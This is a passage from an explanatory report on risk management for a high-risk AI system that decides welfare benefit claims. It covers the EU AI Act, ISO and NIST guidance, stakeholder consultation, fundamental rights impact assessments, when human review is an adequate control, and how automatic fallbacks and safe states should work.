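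The hold is a new control with its own hazards. A false alarm on a Friday would delay every refusal, including the correct ones, until Monday. The agency has to repeat the risk analysis for the hold, but usually in less depth, because delaying a refusal over a weekend does much less damage than issuing a wrong one.

### What the methods miss in systems that learn from data

FMEA works best on parts with a limited number of known ways to fail, such as a valve that can stick open or shut. A learned model can contain millions of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a step like "check the date of the wage". The analyst can write "model wrongly refuses a claim" in the table without knowing which combinations of age, earnings and family size produce the error. It may also be unclear which decisions count as wrong. *ISO IEC TR 5469 2024* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional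 safety, covers vague specifications and changes in the environment, among other issues. For example, a new type of employment contract could make an old model unreliable even if nobody changes its code.

For the most capable general-purpose models, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear which hazardous events an analyst should identify. The benefits system is easier to analyse because it can fail claimants in only a few ways: a wrong refusal, a wrong approval, a wrong amount or a late decision. Defenders of STPA can reply that an analyst can ask what happens when the model errs without knowing why it errs. The agency can therefore protect households from a wrong refusal whatever its cause. But the fallback then has to be broad. If the agency cannot tell which refusals are doubtful, it has to refer all of them to staff, and it may not have enough.

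Another reply is to keep the established process and add questions about machine learning. ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged and covers risks from data management, unwanted bias, training and testing. This should help analysts find more causes, but they still have to think of the right question before the system goes into use.

Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody thought of, which is the purpose of the third step in Article 9(2). Appeals reveal only some of the wrong refusals. If one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, 100 wrong refusals a month will lead to only 20 appeals, and the people least able to appeal may be those who most need the money. Caseworkers can avoid this bias by deciding a random sample of refused claims again, using independent data. But a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of missing an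 error that affects one refusal in 1,000. For a 95% chance of seeing that error at least once, caseworkers would have to decide about 3,000 refused claims again, which would take more than seven months for a team that handles 400 a month.

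## Who must be identified and consulted?

Caseworkers rechecking refused claims might take seven months to find a rare error that a claimant or debt adviser could describe in one telephone call. Risk management documents therefore ask organisations to identify the people a system affects and listen to them. Most of these provisions are guidance, but Article 27 of the AI Act will oblige some deployers to identify the groups their system is likely to affect. It does not require them to consult those groups.

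### What the guidance recommends

In ISO 31000, a stakeholder is anyone who can influence a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. Beliefs matter in practice because a rumour that the benefits system refuses everyone with a part-time job would stop some eligible people from applying, even if it is false.

ISO recommends considering stakeholders' views even when setting the risk criteria, so the benefits agency would ask the tenants' advice service before it promises to correct errors within five working days. Consultation can also help the agency choose between controls, because stakeholders may accept one more readily than another that works equally well. For instance, claimants might prefer a quick telephone check to a provisional payment they may have to repay.

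Being consulted doesn't give stakeholders a vote. IADC's *Communication and consultation*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, reproduces the definition from ISO's 2009 risk management vocabulary, in which consultation affects a decision "through influence rather than power". If the agency listens to the tenants' advisers and then keeps its five-day limit, it has still consulted them.

NIST's framework uses the term "AI actors" for the people and organisations involved with a system, and in some places includes affected communities among them. Under Govern 5, an organisation should have policies for collecting, ranking and using feedback from outside the team that developed or deployed the system. It should also have a way for that team to build the feedback into the design once someone has assessed it. Under Map 5.2, it should have staff and documented procedures for regular contact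 with AI actors, to learn about the system's good, bad and unexpected effects.

An organisation could follow this wording and consult very few people. "Outside the team" can include people inside the organisation, so comments from the agency's own finance department would count. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST has organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an agency willing to take more risk may consult less. Measure 3.3 is more useful to claimants. It covers channels for reporting problems and appealing outcomes, and organisations are to use those reports and appeals when they evaluate the system. If 20 claimants a month win appeals because of an old payroll record, the system's error rate should include those 20 errors.

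ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment, which means assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO (2025) describes the standard as guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, a good assessment includes consulting people the system affects directly or indirectly, such as users and vulnerable groups. The standard's annexes contain a sample template, with a place for interested parties, and a classification of harms and benefits. The recommendations are voluntary, although CMS calls several of them "requirements".

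Organisations should repeat the assessment when the system's purpose, users, surroundings or governing law changes. If the agency closed its local offices, the software would stay the same but more people would depend on the online form, so the agency should assess the impact again.

### The duty in Article 27

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system of a type listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk for some types of insurance. The benefits agency and a bank that scores borrowers therefore have to carry out an assessment. A private retailer that sorts job applications does not, and neither does a hospital whose treatment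 software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The amended text, which appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
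5. how it will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

A fallback belongs under the last point. For example, the agency would have to state what happens to claimants if the system starts refusing them because payroll records arrive late.

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the information when it changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. But a provider's assessment might describe claimants in general and leave out the homeless people who depend on a particular office.

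The Commission's AI Office has drafted a questionnaire that deployers will have to use for these assessments once it is final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027. The draft follows the six points above, which do not include consultation.

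Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues point out in *Proposing PaFRIA* that Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders. A recital explains a law but does not create a duty by itself. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to creating one, since an organisation that has to assess the risks of using personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, has an entry for these views in its data protection part.

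Since the European Parliament and Council amended Article 27 in July 2026, deployers have been able to copy relevant parts of the data protection assessment into the rights assessment. The agency could therefore consult claimants once and use their answers in both assessments. But the system holds no data on people who never managed to file a claim, so the agency would miss them if it consulted only the people in its records.

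US federal agencies have a more direct duty, because memorandum M-25-21 requires them to take feedback from users and the public on high-impact AI.

### A stakeholder map for the benefits system

A stakeholder map lists the people and organisations with an interest in a system. It is most useful for designing fallbacks if it also records what each group knows and which control follows from that knowledge. For the benefits system it might look like this:

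| Group | What they could lose | What they know that the designers may not | Control that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Income, housing or health | A job ended last week, or an employer always reports wages late | A notice that gives the reason for a proposed refusal and the date of the data |
| People who cannot use the online form | The entire benefit, because they may never claim | Which question or login step stops them | A phone line whose staff can file the claim |
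| Caseworkers | Time, and their reputation if they approve errors they had no time to check | Which records are often wrong | Authority to hold a claim, and a limit on referrals per person |
| Overseers | Their position, if managers blame them for errors they could not stop | Which alarms staff ignore, and when nobody is on duty | A power to pause refusals |
| Provider | The contract, and money if it faces a penalty | Its support staff hear about faults at other agencies | A contractual duty to warn the agency and restore an earlier version |
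| Appeals body | Time, and public confidence in its work | Which errors recur, and which legal tests the system misapplies | A channel for reporting patterns, with a deadline for the agency's reply |
| Advice charities | Staff time and emergency funds | How soon landlords start eviction proceedings | A named contact who can hold an urgent refusal |

People who cannot use the online form are the easiest to overlook. Suppose 500 eligible people a month give up on it. They are not among the 10,000 claims, so the error rate stays at 3%. If the agency counted them, 800 of 10,500 people (7.6%) would have had the wrong outcome. A survey on the agency's website would miss them too, so the agency would have to look for them through libraries, local offices and charities.

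Consulting a few claimants also cannot replace consulting charities. If a problem affects 5% of claimants, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody who has experienced it. A charity that advises 200 claimants a month will probably have seen it several times. However, people who seek a charity's help may have different problems from those who do not. The agency therefore needs to consult claimants, charities and its own caseworkers, who see the claims of people who never contact a charity.

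### Who can trigger a fallback?

Some people on the map can start a fallback themselves. A caseworker with the right authority can put a doubtful claim on hold, an overseer can pause all refusals, and the provider can withdraw a faulty version. An appeals body can usually reverse an individual refusal, but by then the family may have missed a rent payment.

When there is no fallback, claimants, people who cannot use the form, and charities suffer the effects but can often do no more than complain. The system continues until someone with authority acts, which took years in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

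The agency can let claimants trigger human review themselves. Suppose the system refuses 2,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly, and each notice lets the claimant delay the refusal by reporting that the data are out of date. If half of the wrongly refused claimants and a tenth of the others did so, caseworkers would receive 50 + 190 = 240 extra claims a month. A team that can decide 400 claims a month and already has 300 routine referrals would have room for only 100 of them.

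The agency could hire more caseworkers or offer the option only to households with no other income. If these households received 500 of the refusals, 40 of them wrong, the same response rates would produce 20 + 46 = 66 extra claims, which the team could handle. Under this limit, however, 30 wrongly refused claimants who would have used the option must appeal instead.

This trigger works only for people who receive the notice and understand it. Giving charities the right to put an urgent refusal on hold would help some of the others. People who never filed a claim have no refusal to put on hold, so they need another way to apply.

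### Does consultation change the design?

In a report on high-risk AI, the EU's fundamental rights agency found that many developers, sellers and users do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights (FRA, 2025). People outside the project might supply some of that knowledge.

The guidance supports consultation more with reasoning than with measured results. ISO 31000 treats stakeholder involvement as a principle that leads to better informed risk management, but its bibliography lists only one work, a standard on assessment techniques. NIST lists benefits of consultation, such as checking assumptions about how people will use a system, but gives no figures for them.

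Research on lawmaking gives some reason to doubt that consultation works well. FRA interviewed experts about how governments consult civil society and human rights bodies on new laws. National consultation procedures exist, but the interviews revealed that people often consider them poorly timed, inaccessible, not meaningful enough and ineffective. These findings show how participants see consultation but do not establish how many laws changed as a result, and designing a benefits system differs from drafting a law.

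The same criticism applies to AI, where consultation can easily become a formality. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises the article for its limited scope, minimal procedural safeguards and lack of binding requirements for participation. For example, an agency could sign the software contract in March, invite charities to comment in May and complete its assessment in June. By then, even improving the refusal letter might require a paid change to the contract.

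This is arguably a reason to consult earlier and record what happens to the comments. ISO recommends that consultation be timely and that organisations report back and make improvements. More detailed methods exist. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase assessment for public authorities, and Ullstein and colleagues propose a participatory process for deployers. The agency could consult before it invites bids, pay charities for their time, and publish each suggestion with its response. But these steps are voluntary, and an agency that wants only a completed form can skip them.

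Such a record would also let the agency test whether consultation works. Before consulting, its designers could list the hazards they know, then count how many the consultation adds. If the agency consults two groups separately, it can roughly estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose charity advisers name 20 hazards and caseworkers name 15, with five on both lists. The caseworkers found a quarter of the advisers' hazards. If they also found a quarter of all hazards, there are 60 in total, and 30 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists.

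The agency should also count how many of the listed hazards led to a change, such as a new referral rule, and check whether wrong refusals fell afterwards, because listing more hazards does not protect anyone by itself.

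## When is human review an adequate control?

Human review of a system's decisions is an adequate control only if the provider has already removed the risks that better design can remove, reviewers can act before the harm becomes irreversible, and reviewers prevent more harm than their own errors cause. Someone must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is especially hard when the harm is to a fundamental right.

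### Where review ranks among controls

Product-safety standards rank controls in order of preference. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains the order for medical devices. The manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, for example by placing live electrical parts where nobody can touch them. If that is not possible, it adds protective measures such as barriers and alarms. If the risk is still too high, it provides information, including warnings, instructions and training.

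The AI Act sets a similar order in Article 9(5), whose current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 9*. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if software can compare the date of a payroll record with the date of a job loss, the provider should not leave that comparison to caseworkers, even with a good manual.

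For the late payroll record, the order might look like this:

| Step | Possible control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system uses a daily payroll feed, so fewer old wages reach it | Some employers still report late |
| Protective measure (automatic fallback) | The system holds a refusal if the record is older than the job loss | The rule covers only cases its designers thought of |
| Protective measure (override) | A caseworker checks proposed refusals and can replace them | The caseworker has to notice the error every time |
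| Information | The screen shows a warning, and staff learn about late records | Staff short of time may ignore it |

Alerts are harder to classify as either protective measures or information. BSI counts an alarm as a protective measure if it calls for immediate attention to a hazardous situation. The Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, a guide for medical device makers, treats a pop-up as information when it tells the user that two drugs reinforce each other. In the benefits system, a message that a caseworker can close with one click is probably information too, but blocking the refusal until the caseworker enters the date of the job loss is closer to a protective measure.

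Human review belongs mainly among the protective measures. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, describes oversight as an external risk control that providers must implement and verify. But review also depends on training, which comes last in the order of risk controls, so it is reasonable to prefer an automatic hold where a simple rule can identify the doubtful cases. A caseworker is still useful for cases that no rule anticipated, such as when a claimant writes that a former employer used the wrong name.

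Human oversight is compulsory for high-risk systems, however well they are designed. It should prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements (Article 14(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly describe oversight as one layer of a larger risk management arrangement, because it cannot address every risk.

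Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily exempt a system from the high-risk rules either. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a system stays high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification if the person reviewing its output cannot in fact overturn it.

### Can the reviewer act in time?

A reviewer can prevent irreversible harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm can no longer be undone

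Reaction time starts when the system produces the wrong output, and any time the case spends in a queue counts towards detection. Gaube and colleagues identify several conditions that affect reaction time. Overseers need relevant information early enough, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that works in the situation. If a caseworker spots an error in five minutes but needs a manager's signature, which takes three days, the reaction time is at least three days.

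Some assumed figures show how the test works in three different settings:

| Wrong output | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time until irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system stops a household's benefit payment on suspicion of fraud | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days, when the rent is due |
| A trading system sends a faulty order | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Less than 1 second, when the market executes it |
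| A bank's system refuses a mortgage | 4 days | 3 days | 1 day | 8 days | 10 days, when the seller's deadline passes |

Human review is an adequate control for the payment stop because it can correct an error two days before the household would miss the rent. If a longer queue raises the detection time from three days to six, the whole process takes eight days and the household misses the rent. The agency could pay the arrears later, but that might not reverse an eviction or an illness. The agency should also use the deadline of the households with the least time, because an average that includes people with savings would make a slow review look safe.

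No realistic amount of training would make a person fast enough to stop the trading order. Someone could still stop later orders, but if they took 30 seconds to act, a system sending 100 faulty orders a second would already have sent 3,000. An automatic limit that blocks trading after 20 unusual orders would stop that system in a fifth of a second. People can set the limit beforehand and review it afterwards, which Gaube and colleagues would call systemic oversight rather than real-time oversight of individual outputs.

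Human review is adequate in the mortgage case only because the applicant complains within four days. If the bank relied on a monthly sample to find wrong refusals, it could take weeks to find this one, and the applicant would lose the house. The bank could instead review every refusal before sending it, but that would use up time the applicant needs to approach another lender. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose active human involvement for medium- and high-risk uses and lighter supervision for low-risk ones, and acknowledge that review can delay urgent decisions. The level of risk alone therefore cannot determine how much human involvement to require. For example, a faulty trading order may be very costly, but a person cannot check it in time.

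An organisation whose review fails the test can shorten the reaction time or postpone the harm. The agency could, for example, continue payments for ten days before a stop takes effect. If an organisation can do neither, it needs an automatic fallback or should not let the system make the decision.

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has clauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload and conflict. Only its contents list, published by DIN, is public, and the list contains no time limits or thresholds. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review could suit a small underpayment that the agency can correct next month, but it would come too late to stop the trading order.

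Human review can stop being adequate when caseworkers are overloaded, even if the software hasn't changed. If caseworkers receive 600 referrals a month but can decide only 400, they will have a backlog of 100 claims after two weeks, or about five working days of work. If the agency has promised to correct errors within five working days, a claim that joins the queue then will miss the deadline, because the wait alone takes up that time. The agency therefore needs to test review times at the highest expected volume as well as on a normal day.

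### Does review remove more errors than it adds?

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 of the agency's monthly decisions, of which 300 are wrong. If they catch 60% of the errors, 120 remain. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions, they add 97 errors, for a total of 217 instead of 300. If they catch only 30% and add the same 97 errors, the total is 307, which is more than without review.

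More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of errors caught × number of wrong decisions > share of correct decisions wrongly changed × number of correct decisions

In this example, reviewers must catch more than 97 of the 300 errors, or about 32%, to improve on the system. This share rises as the system becomes more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and reviewers still changed 1% of the correct ones, they would add 99 errors and would have to catch all 100 to improve the result. A software update that makes the system more accurate could therefore turn a helpful review into one that adds errors overall, even if the reviewers work as before. The catch rates are assumptions, and the agency should replace them with measurements of its own staff.

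The total also hides who suffers the errors. Assume that the system refuses 2,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and approves 8,000, 200 of them wrongly. If reviewers perform equally well on both groups, the results are:

| Review | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| All decisions, 60% of errors caught | 118 | 99 | 217 |
| All decisions, 30% of errors caught | 148 | 159 | 307 |
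| Refusals only, 60% of errors caught | 40 | 219 | 259 |

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing every decision cuts total errors by more than a quarter but increases wrong refusals from 100 to 118, because reviewers correct 60 wrong refusals but wrongly overturn 78 correct approvals. An agency that mainly wants to protect households from losing their income would do better to review only refusals, although it would then pay more people who do not qualify. It could also let reviewers question an approval but require a second person to agree before they overturn it.

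Reviewing refusals alone also takes much less time. At six minutes per case, 10,000 reviews take 1,000 hours a month, while 2,000 take 200. The agency could use some of the 800 hours it saves to give caseworkers more time on each refusal, which may help them catch more errors.

Under Article 14(5) of the Act, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a photograph, unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this would be disproportionate under EU or national law. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of false matches, both will miss only 16% (40% × 40%). If the second reviewer trusts the first, they will miss 40%. Separate confirmation is therefore important, and the oversight draft lists a clause on keeping reviewers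 independent.

### What the provider builds and the deployer supplies

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, used alone or together. The provider builds the first type into the system before supplying it, where technically feasible. The second type consists of measures that the provider identifies before supply as appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

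In the benefits system, the provider could build a screen that shows the date of each wage, a button for replacing a refusal, and a hold that stops the letter from going out during review. The agency would appoint trained caseworkers, authorise them to use the button, and limit how many cases each receives. Under Article 26, as VDE summarises it, the agency must also suspend use of the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

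This division is a problem because the provider has to identify and verify oversight measures that depend on another organization's staff. If the provider assumes a 60% catch rate but the agency gives reviewers only one minute per case, the residual risk may be far higher than calculated. The provider can reduce this uncertainty by testing the review with real caseworkers and stating the conditions under which it works, such as a maximum number of cases per reviewer per day.

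Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the probable context of use. A provider that knows most agencies are short of caseworkers should not rely on those agencies to check every refusal. The oversight draft has a clause on the conditions for leaving measures to deployers and another titled "Limitations on residual risk", so the final standard may restrict how much risk a provider can pass on to deployers.

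### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even a good review leaves some errors. Article 9(5) requires a judgement that both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk are acceptable. Both parts are necessary because ten hazards that each cause two households a month to miss the rent might look acceptable separately, but together affect 20 households a month.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter about design and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure. They cited medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same phrase to exclude economic considerations. An industry group of certification bodies reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing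 risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. The final Act limits the design duty to what is technically feasible, but omits the European Parliament's proposed wording that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

The draft prEN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, as ISO 14971 leaves it to the manufacturer. A likely reason is that the draft covers AI systems of every kind, and no single error rate could suit both a benefits system and a cancer test. Another is legitimacy, since a technical committee is poorly placed to decide how many families may lose their income through errors. Fraser and Bello y Villarino regard acceptability as a value judgement that needs guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

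The CEN-CENELEC draft regulates how providers judge whether a risk is acceptable. Providers need a management policy and processes for setting acceptability criteria, and they must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft defines this as what people currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most benefit systems already hold refusals based on old records, a provider whose system does not would struggle to defend the resulting risk as acceptable.

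BSI explains that when a medical device's risk remains too high, the manufacturer considers more controls. If none is practicable, it may ask whether the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If they do not, it must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. The provider of the benefits system could similarly restrict its use so that it cannot automatically refuse households with no other income.

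Providers have a conflict of interest in setting the level, since they also profit from selling the system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose the interpretation of risk that suits them. For example, if 20 households a month miss the rent, a provider could report the probability of that harm as 0.2% per claim, although at least one household is almost certain to miss the rent in any given month. A provider that tested only 300 claims and saw no harm could also report a probability of zero, although the data would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 100 claims a month.

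The paper recommends estimating probability in more than one way and considering severity first. A provider following this advice would examine the risk of someone losing their home before the risk of frequent short delays, even if it expected only one person to lose a home.

### Can an organisation accept a risk to a fundamental right?

Many lawyers object to weighing risks against benefits when the harm is to a right. A patient may accept a small risk of injury from a treatment because they expect to benefit from it, but a family that loses its income through a wrong refusal gains nothing from faster decisions for other claimants. Prinzie, a contributor to the draft risk management standard, writes in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* that a system that wrongly rejects a student may infringe the right to education, and that the system's benefits typically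 cannot compensate for this. Prinzie also notes a lack of methods for defining acceptable residual risks to rights, whereas many exist for health and safety.

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* raises a related objection, arguing that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and requires a court's decision. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

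The main reply is that the law already weighs most rights against other interests. *Limitations of Fundamental Rights in EU Law* explains that the rights in the EU Charter are generally not absolute and that courts assess limits on them by their proportionality. For example, an agency may require personal data from claimants to check their eligibility, if it asks for no more than it needs. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) also argues that interferences with rights lie on a spectrum, rather than rights being simply respected or violated, and that assessors can and should measure their severity. An assessor can rank one interference as worse than another without giving either a monetary value.

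The standards committee has tried to include this kind of test. According to *Anita Prinzie*, a profile published by the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, a version of the risk management draft referred to necessity and proportionality when assessing interference with rights that can be limited. Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no such balancing.

The reply works better for deliberate limits on rights than for mistakes. A rule that makes every claimant wait five days for a check may be proportionate because the check serves a purpose, whereas wrongly refusing an eligible parent serves none. The agency can defend its choice of procedure, for example if the system and its reviewers make fewer and less serious errors than caseworkers working alone, but that does not make the individual refusal lawful. Even if the provider has judged five such refusals a month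 acceptable, each of the five households still needs a way to get its decision corrected in time to pay the rent.

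## How should an automatic fallback work?

An automatic fallback starts even if no person has noticed a problem. Its designers have to decide what triggers it, what state it puts the system in, who or what decides claims in the meantime, what the agency tells the people affected, and when the system may return to service. If they leave any of these questions open, somebody will have to settle them during the failure.

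Suppose a faulty overnight data transfer attaches other people's wages to some of the agency's claims. The system normally decides 500 claims a working day and refuses 100. The day after the transfer, it is on course to refuse 300, and the repair will take three working days.

### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires technical and organisational measures against errors and faults in high-risk systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional forms of redundancy that these measures "may include".

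A backup lets decisions continue by another route, while a fail-safe plan stops the system. The recital behind the article, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. Neither the article nor the recital specifies what should happen to claims left undecided when the system stops.

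Under the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, the provider should build in alerts to the people responsible and an automatic shutdown if none of them responds within a time established as safe. AESIA also recommends keeping copies of data and models in more than one location, as in its example of a police system that runs in several data centres so that a failure in one does not interrupt it. This protects against a lost server but would not help with the wrong wages, because every copy would contain the same error and lead to the same refusals. Deployers should know the backup plan and have staff who can carry it out.

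NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of its voluntary Playbook, comes closer to a complete plan. Under Manage 2.1, an organisation considers viable non-AI alternatives and the resources they need, so the agency would work out before launch how many claims its caseworkers could decide unaided. Manage 2.2 covers keeping a system useful as conditions change, partly through business rules that restrict its output, such as a ban on automatic refusals based on old records. Manage 2.3 covers recovery from a previously unidentified risk. Manage 2.4 covers how a system that departs from its intended use is bypassed or deactivated, and who is responsible for doing it. NIST suggests setting thresholds for bypassing or deactivating the system, keeping backup systems, and reviewing the consequences upstream and downstream. For the agency, these might include payroll records piling up unread and a household left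 without a decision.

### The trigger

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) describes a system as moving between states. A person can start a transition, for example when a supervisor presses a button. The system can also start one when a condition is met, such as too many refusals, or an outside event can force one, such as the payroll feed going down.

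ISO/IEC also distinguish sufficient conditions, which cause the transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must be met but do not cause it by themselves. If the rule is "hold all refusals once there are more than 130 in a day", the count is sufficient. If a supervisor must also confirm the hold, the count is only necessary, and the system will not hold refusals while the supervisor is asleep. AESIA's combination of an alert and a time limit gives people a chance to respond without making the hold depend on them.

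The agency could base the limit on ordinary variation in daily refusals. With 500 independent claims a day and a refusal rate of 20%, the count would exceed 110 by chance on about one working day in eight, but would exceed 130 less than once in five years, so a limit of 130 would cause few false alarms. On the day of the faulty transfer, it would still let through about 130 refusals, about 87 of them due to the fault. If the agency sends its letters the next morning, the hold can catch those refusals as well.

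A limit on the total cannot detect a small, steady error. Late payroll records cause 24 wrong refusals a month, or about one a day, which is too few to stand out from the ordinary variation. The agency needs a separate rule that compares dates on each claim.

### The safe state

ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including one in which nobody knows what the system is doing. A system can work exactly as specified and still be unsafe, or fail and remain safe.

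Their example of a safe failure is a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. Calling this safe is reasonable if only the consequences for the lender count, but it is not safe for an applicant who needs the loan to keep a home. The agency has to decide whose unwanted consequences count before it can name a safe state.

Switching off an automated system that makes decisions about people is often unsafe. A power saw that stops can no longer cut anyone, but a benefits system that stops leaves claimants without income, including those it would have approved. The effect depends on which decision the agency puts on hold. A family keeps receiving money if the decision was to stop an existing benefit, but receives nothing if it was waiting on a new claim.

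For new claims, the agency can choose one of three responses or combine them. In this example, the three-day outage affects 1,500 claims, 300 of them from households with no other income. A quarter of those households turn out not to qualify, and deciding a claim by hand takes 20 minutes.

| Response | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every claim | Claims held on the first day wait about three working days, and those held on the third about one | The 300 households have no income in the meantime |
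| Pay provisionally | A payment of €250 to each of the 300 households costs €75,000 | About 75 households receive €18,750 to which they are not entitled |
| Decide by hand | All 1,500 claims take 500 hours, or the 300 urgent ones 100 hours | The agency may not have the staff, and caseworkers make errors too |

Holding claims is adequate for claimants who can wait without serious harm. Provisional payment suits the 300 households better, because a short delay can do them serious harm and the possible loss to the agency is small and known in advance. But a family that has spent €250 on rent may be unable to repay it, so the agency should decide beforehand whether to recover such payments or write them off. It should also check that benefit law allows it to pay before establishing eligibility. Of the three options, only a manual decision settles a claim, so caseworkers should start with the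 urgent cases while the others wait.

The agency must also be able to put the system into the safe state. ISO/IEC recommend that states be observable, last long enough to test, and be reachable through defined operations. They caution that designers of deep learning systems can never identify every state beforehand, because they cannot determine all possible outputs. A faulty system may also enter an "out of control" state, in which it cannot receive or carry out instructions. The hold on refusal letters should therefore not depend on the model. A separate program could send the letters only after receiving a release signal, so that none would go out if the system broke and sent no signal.

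If a transition fails, ISO/IEC suggest that the system can return to its original state or try again, which takes extra time. But the original state may be the dangerous one. If an agency's hold on refusals fails, the agency does not want the system to resume refusing people while it retries the hold. Some side effects are also irreversible. For example, correcting a refusal letter does not restore a tenancy that the claimant gave up after reading it.

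### The substitute process

Restoring an earlier version of the software is quick and requires no extra staff, but it only helps if the new version caused the fault. Here, the earlier version would still use the incorrect wage data. A simple rule can also take over some claims if it uses different data. For example, it could approve a claim when the former employer has confirmed in writing that the job ended and a bank statement shows no recent wages. It should leave all other claims to caseworkers so that it cannot wrongly refuse anyone.

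AESIA's example shows how a substitute can introduce a new problem. A system ranks employees for promotion, but some of their records are incomplete. The system alerts staff to correct the records and also produces an alternative ranking, using estimates based on employees with complete records to fill the gaps. The alert is a good fallback because it leads to better data. The estimates are riskier because employees with incomplete records may differ from the others. For example, someone who has just returned from parental leave might be ranked using the average recent performance of people who were never away.

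### Notice to the people affected

People need to know about a fallback if it changes what they should do. A claimant whose case is on hold should be told that a fault at the agency caused the delay, when to expect a decision, and how to ask for urgent help. A household that receives a provisional payment should be told whether it may have to repay the money. Without this notice, some claimants will file again, which adds duplicates to the queue, and others may give up.

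The agency must also write to people whom the fault affected before the fallback was triggered. If letters have already gone out to the 87 wrongly refused claimants, each claimant needs a correction that withdraws the refusal and extends any deadline for appeal. With only a notice on the website, claimants would have to work out for themselves whether their own refusal was wrong.

Caseworkers need a different notice that identifies the data they should not trust. If the notice mentions only a "technical problem", they may consult the payroll record and confirm the refusal.

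### Return to service

A system should not go back into use just because it is running again. NIST recommends finding the root cause, preserving material for later investigation, and setting criteria for redeployment. The agency could require that the corrected system agree with caseworkers on a sample of the affected claims and that a named manager approve the restart. It could then restore automated approvals first and automated refusals a day later.

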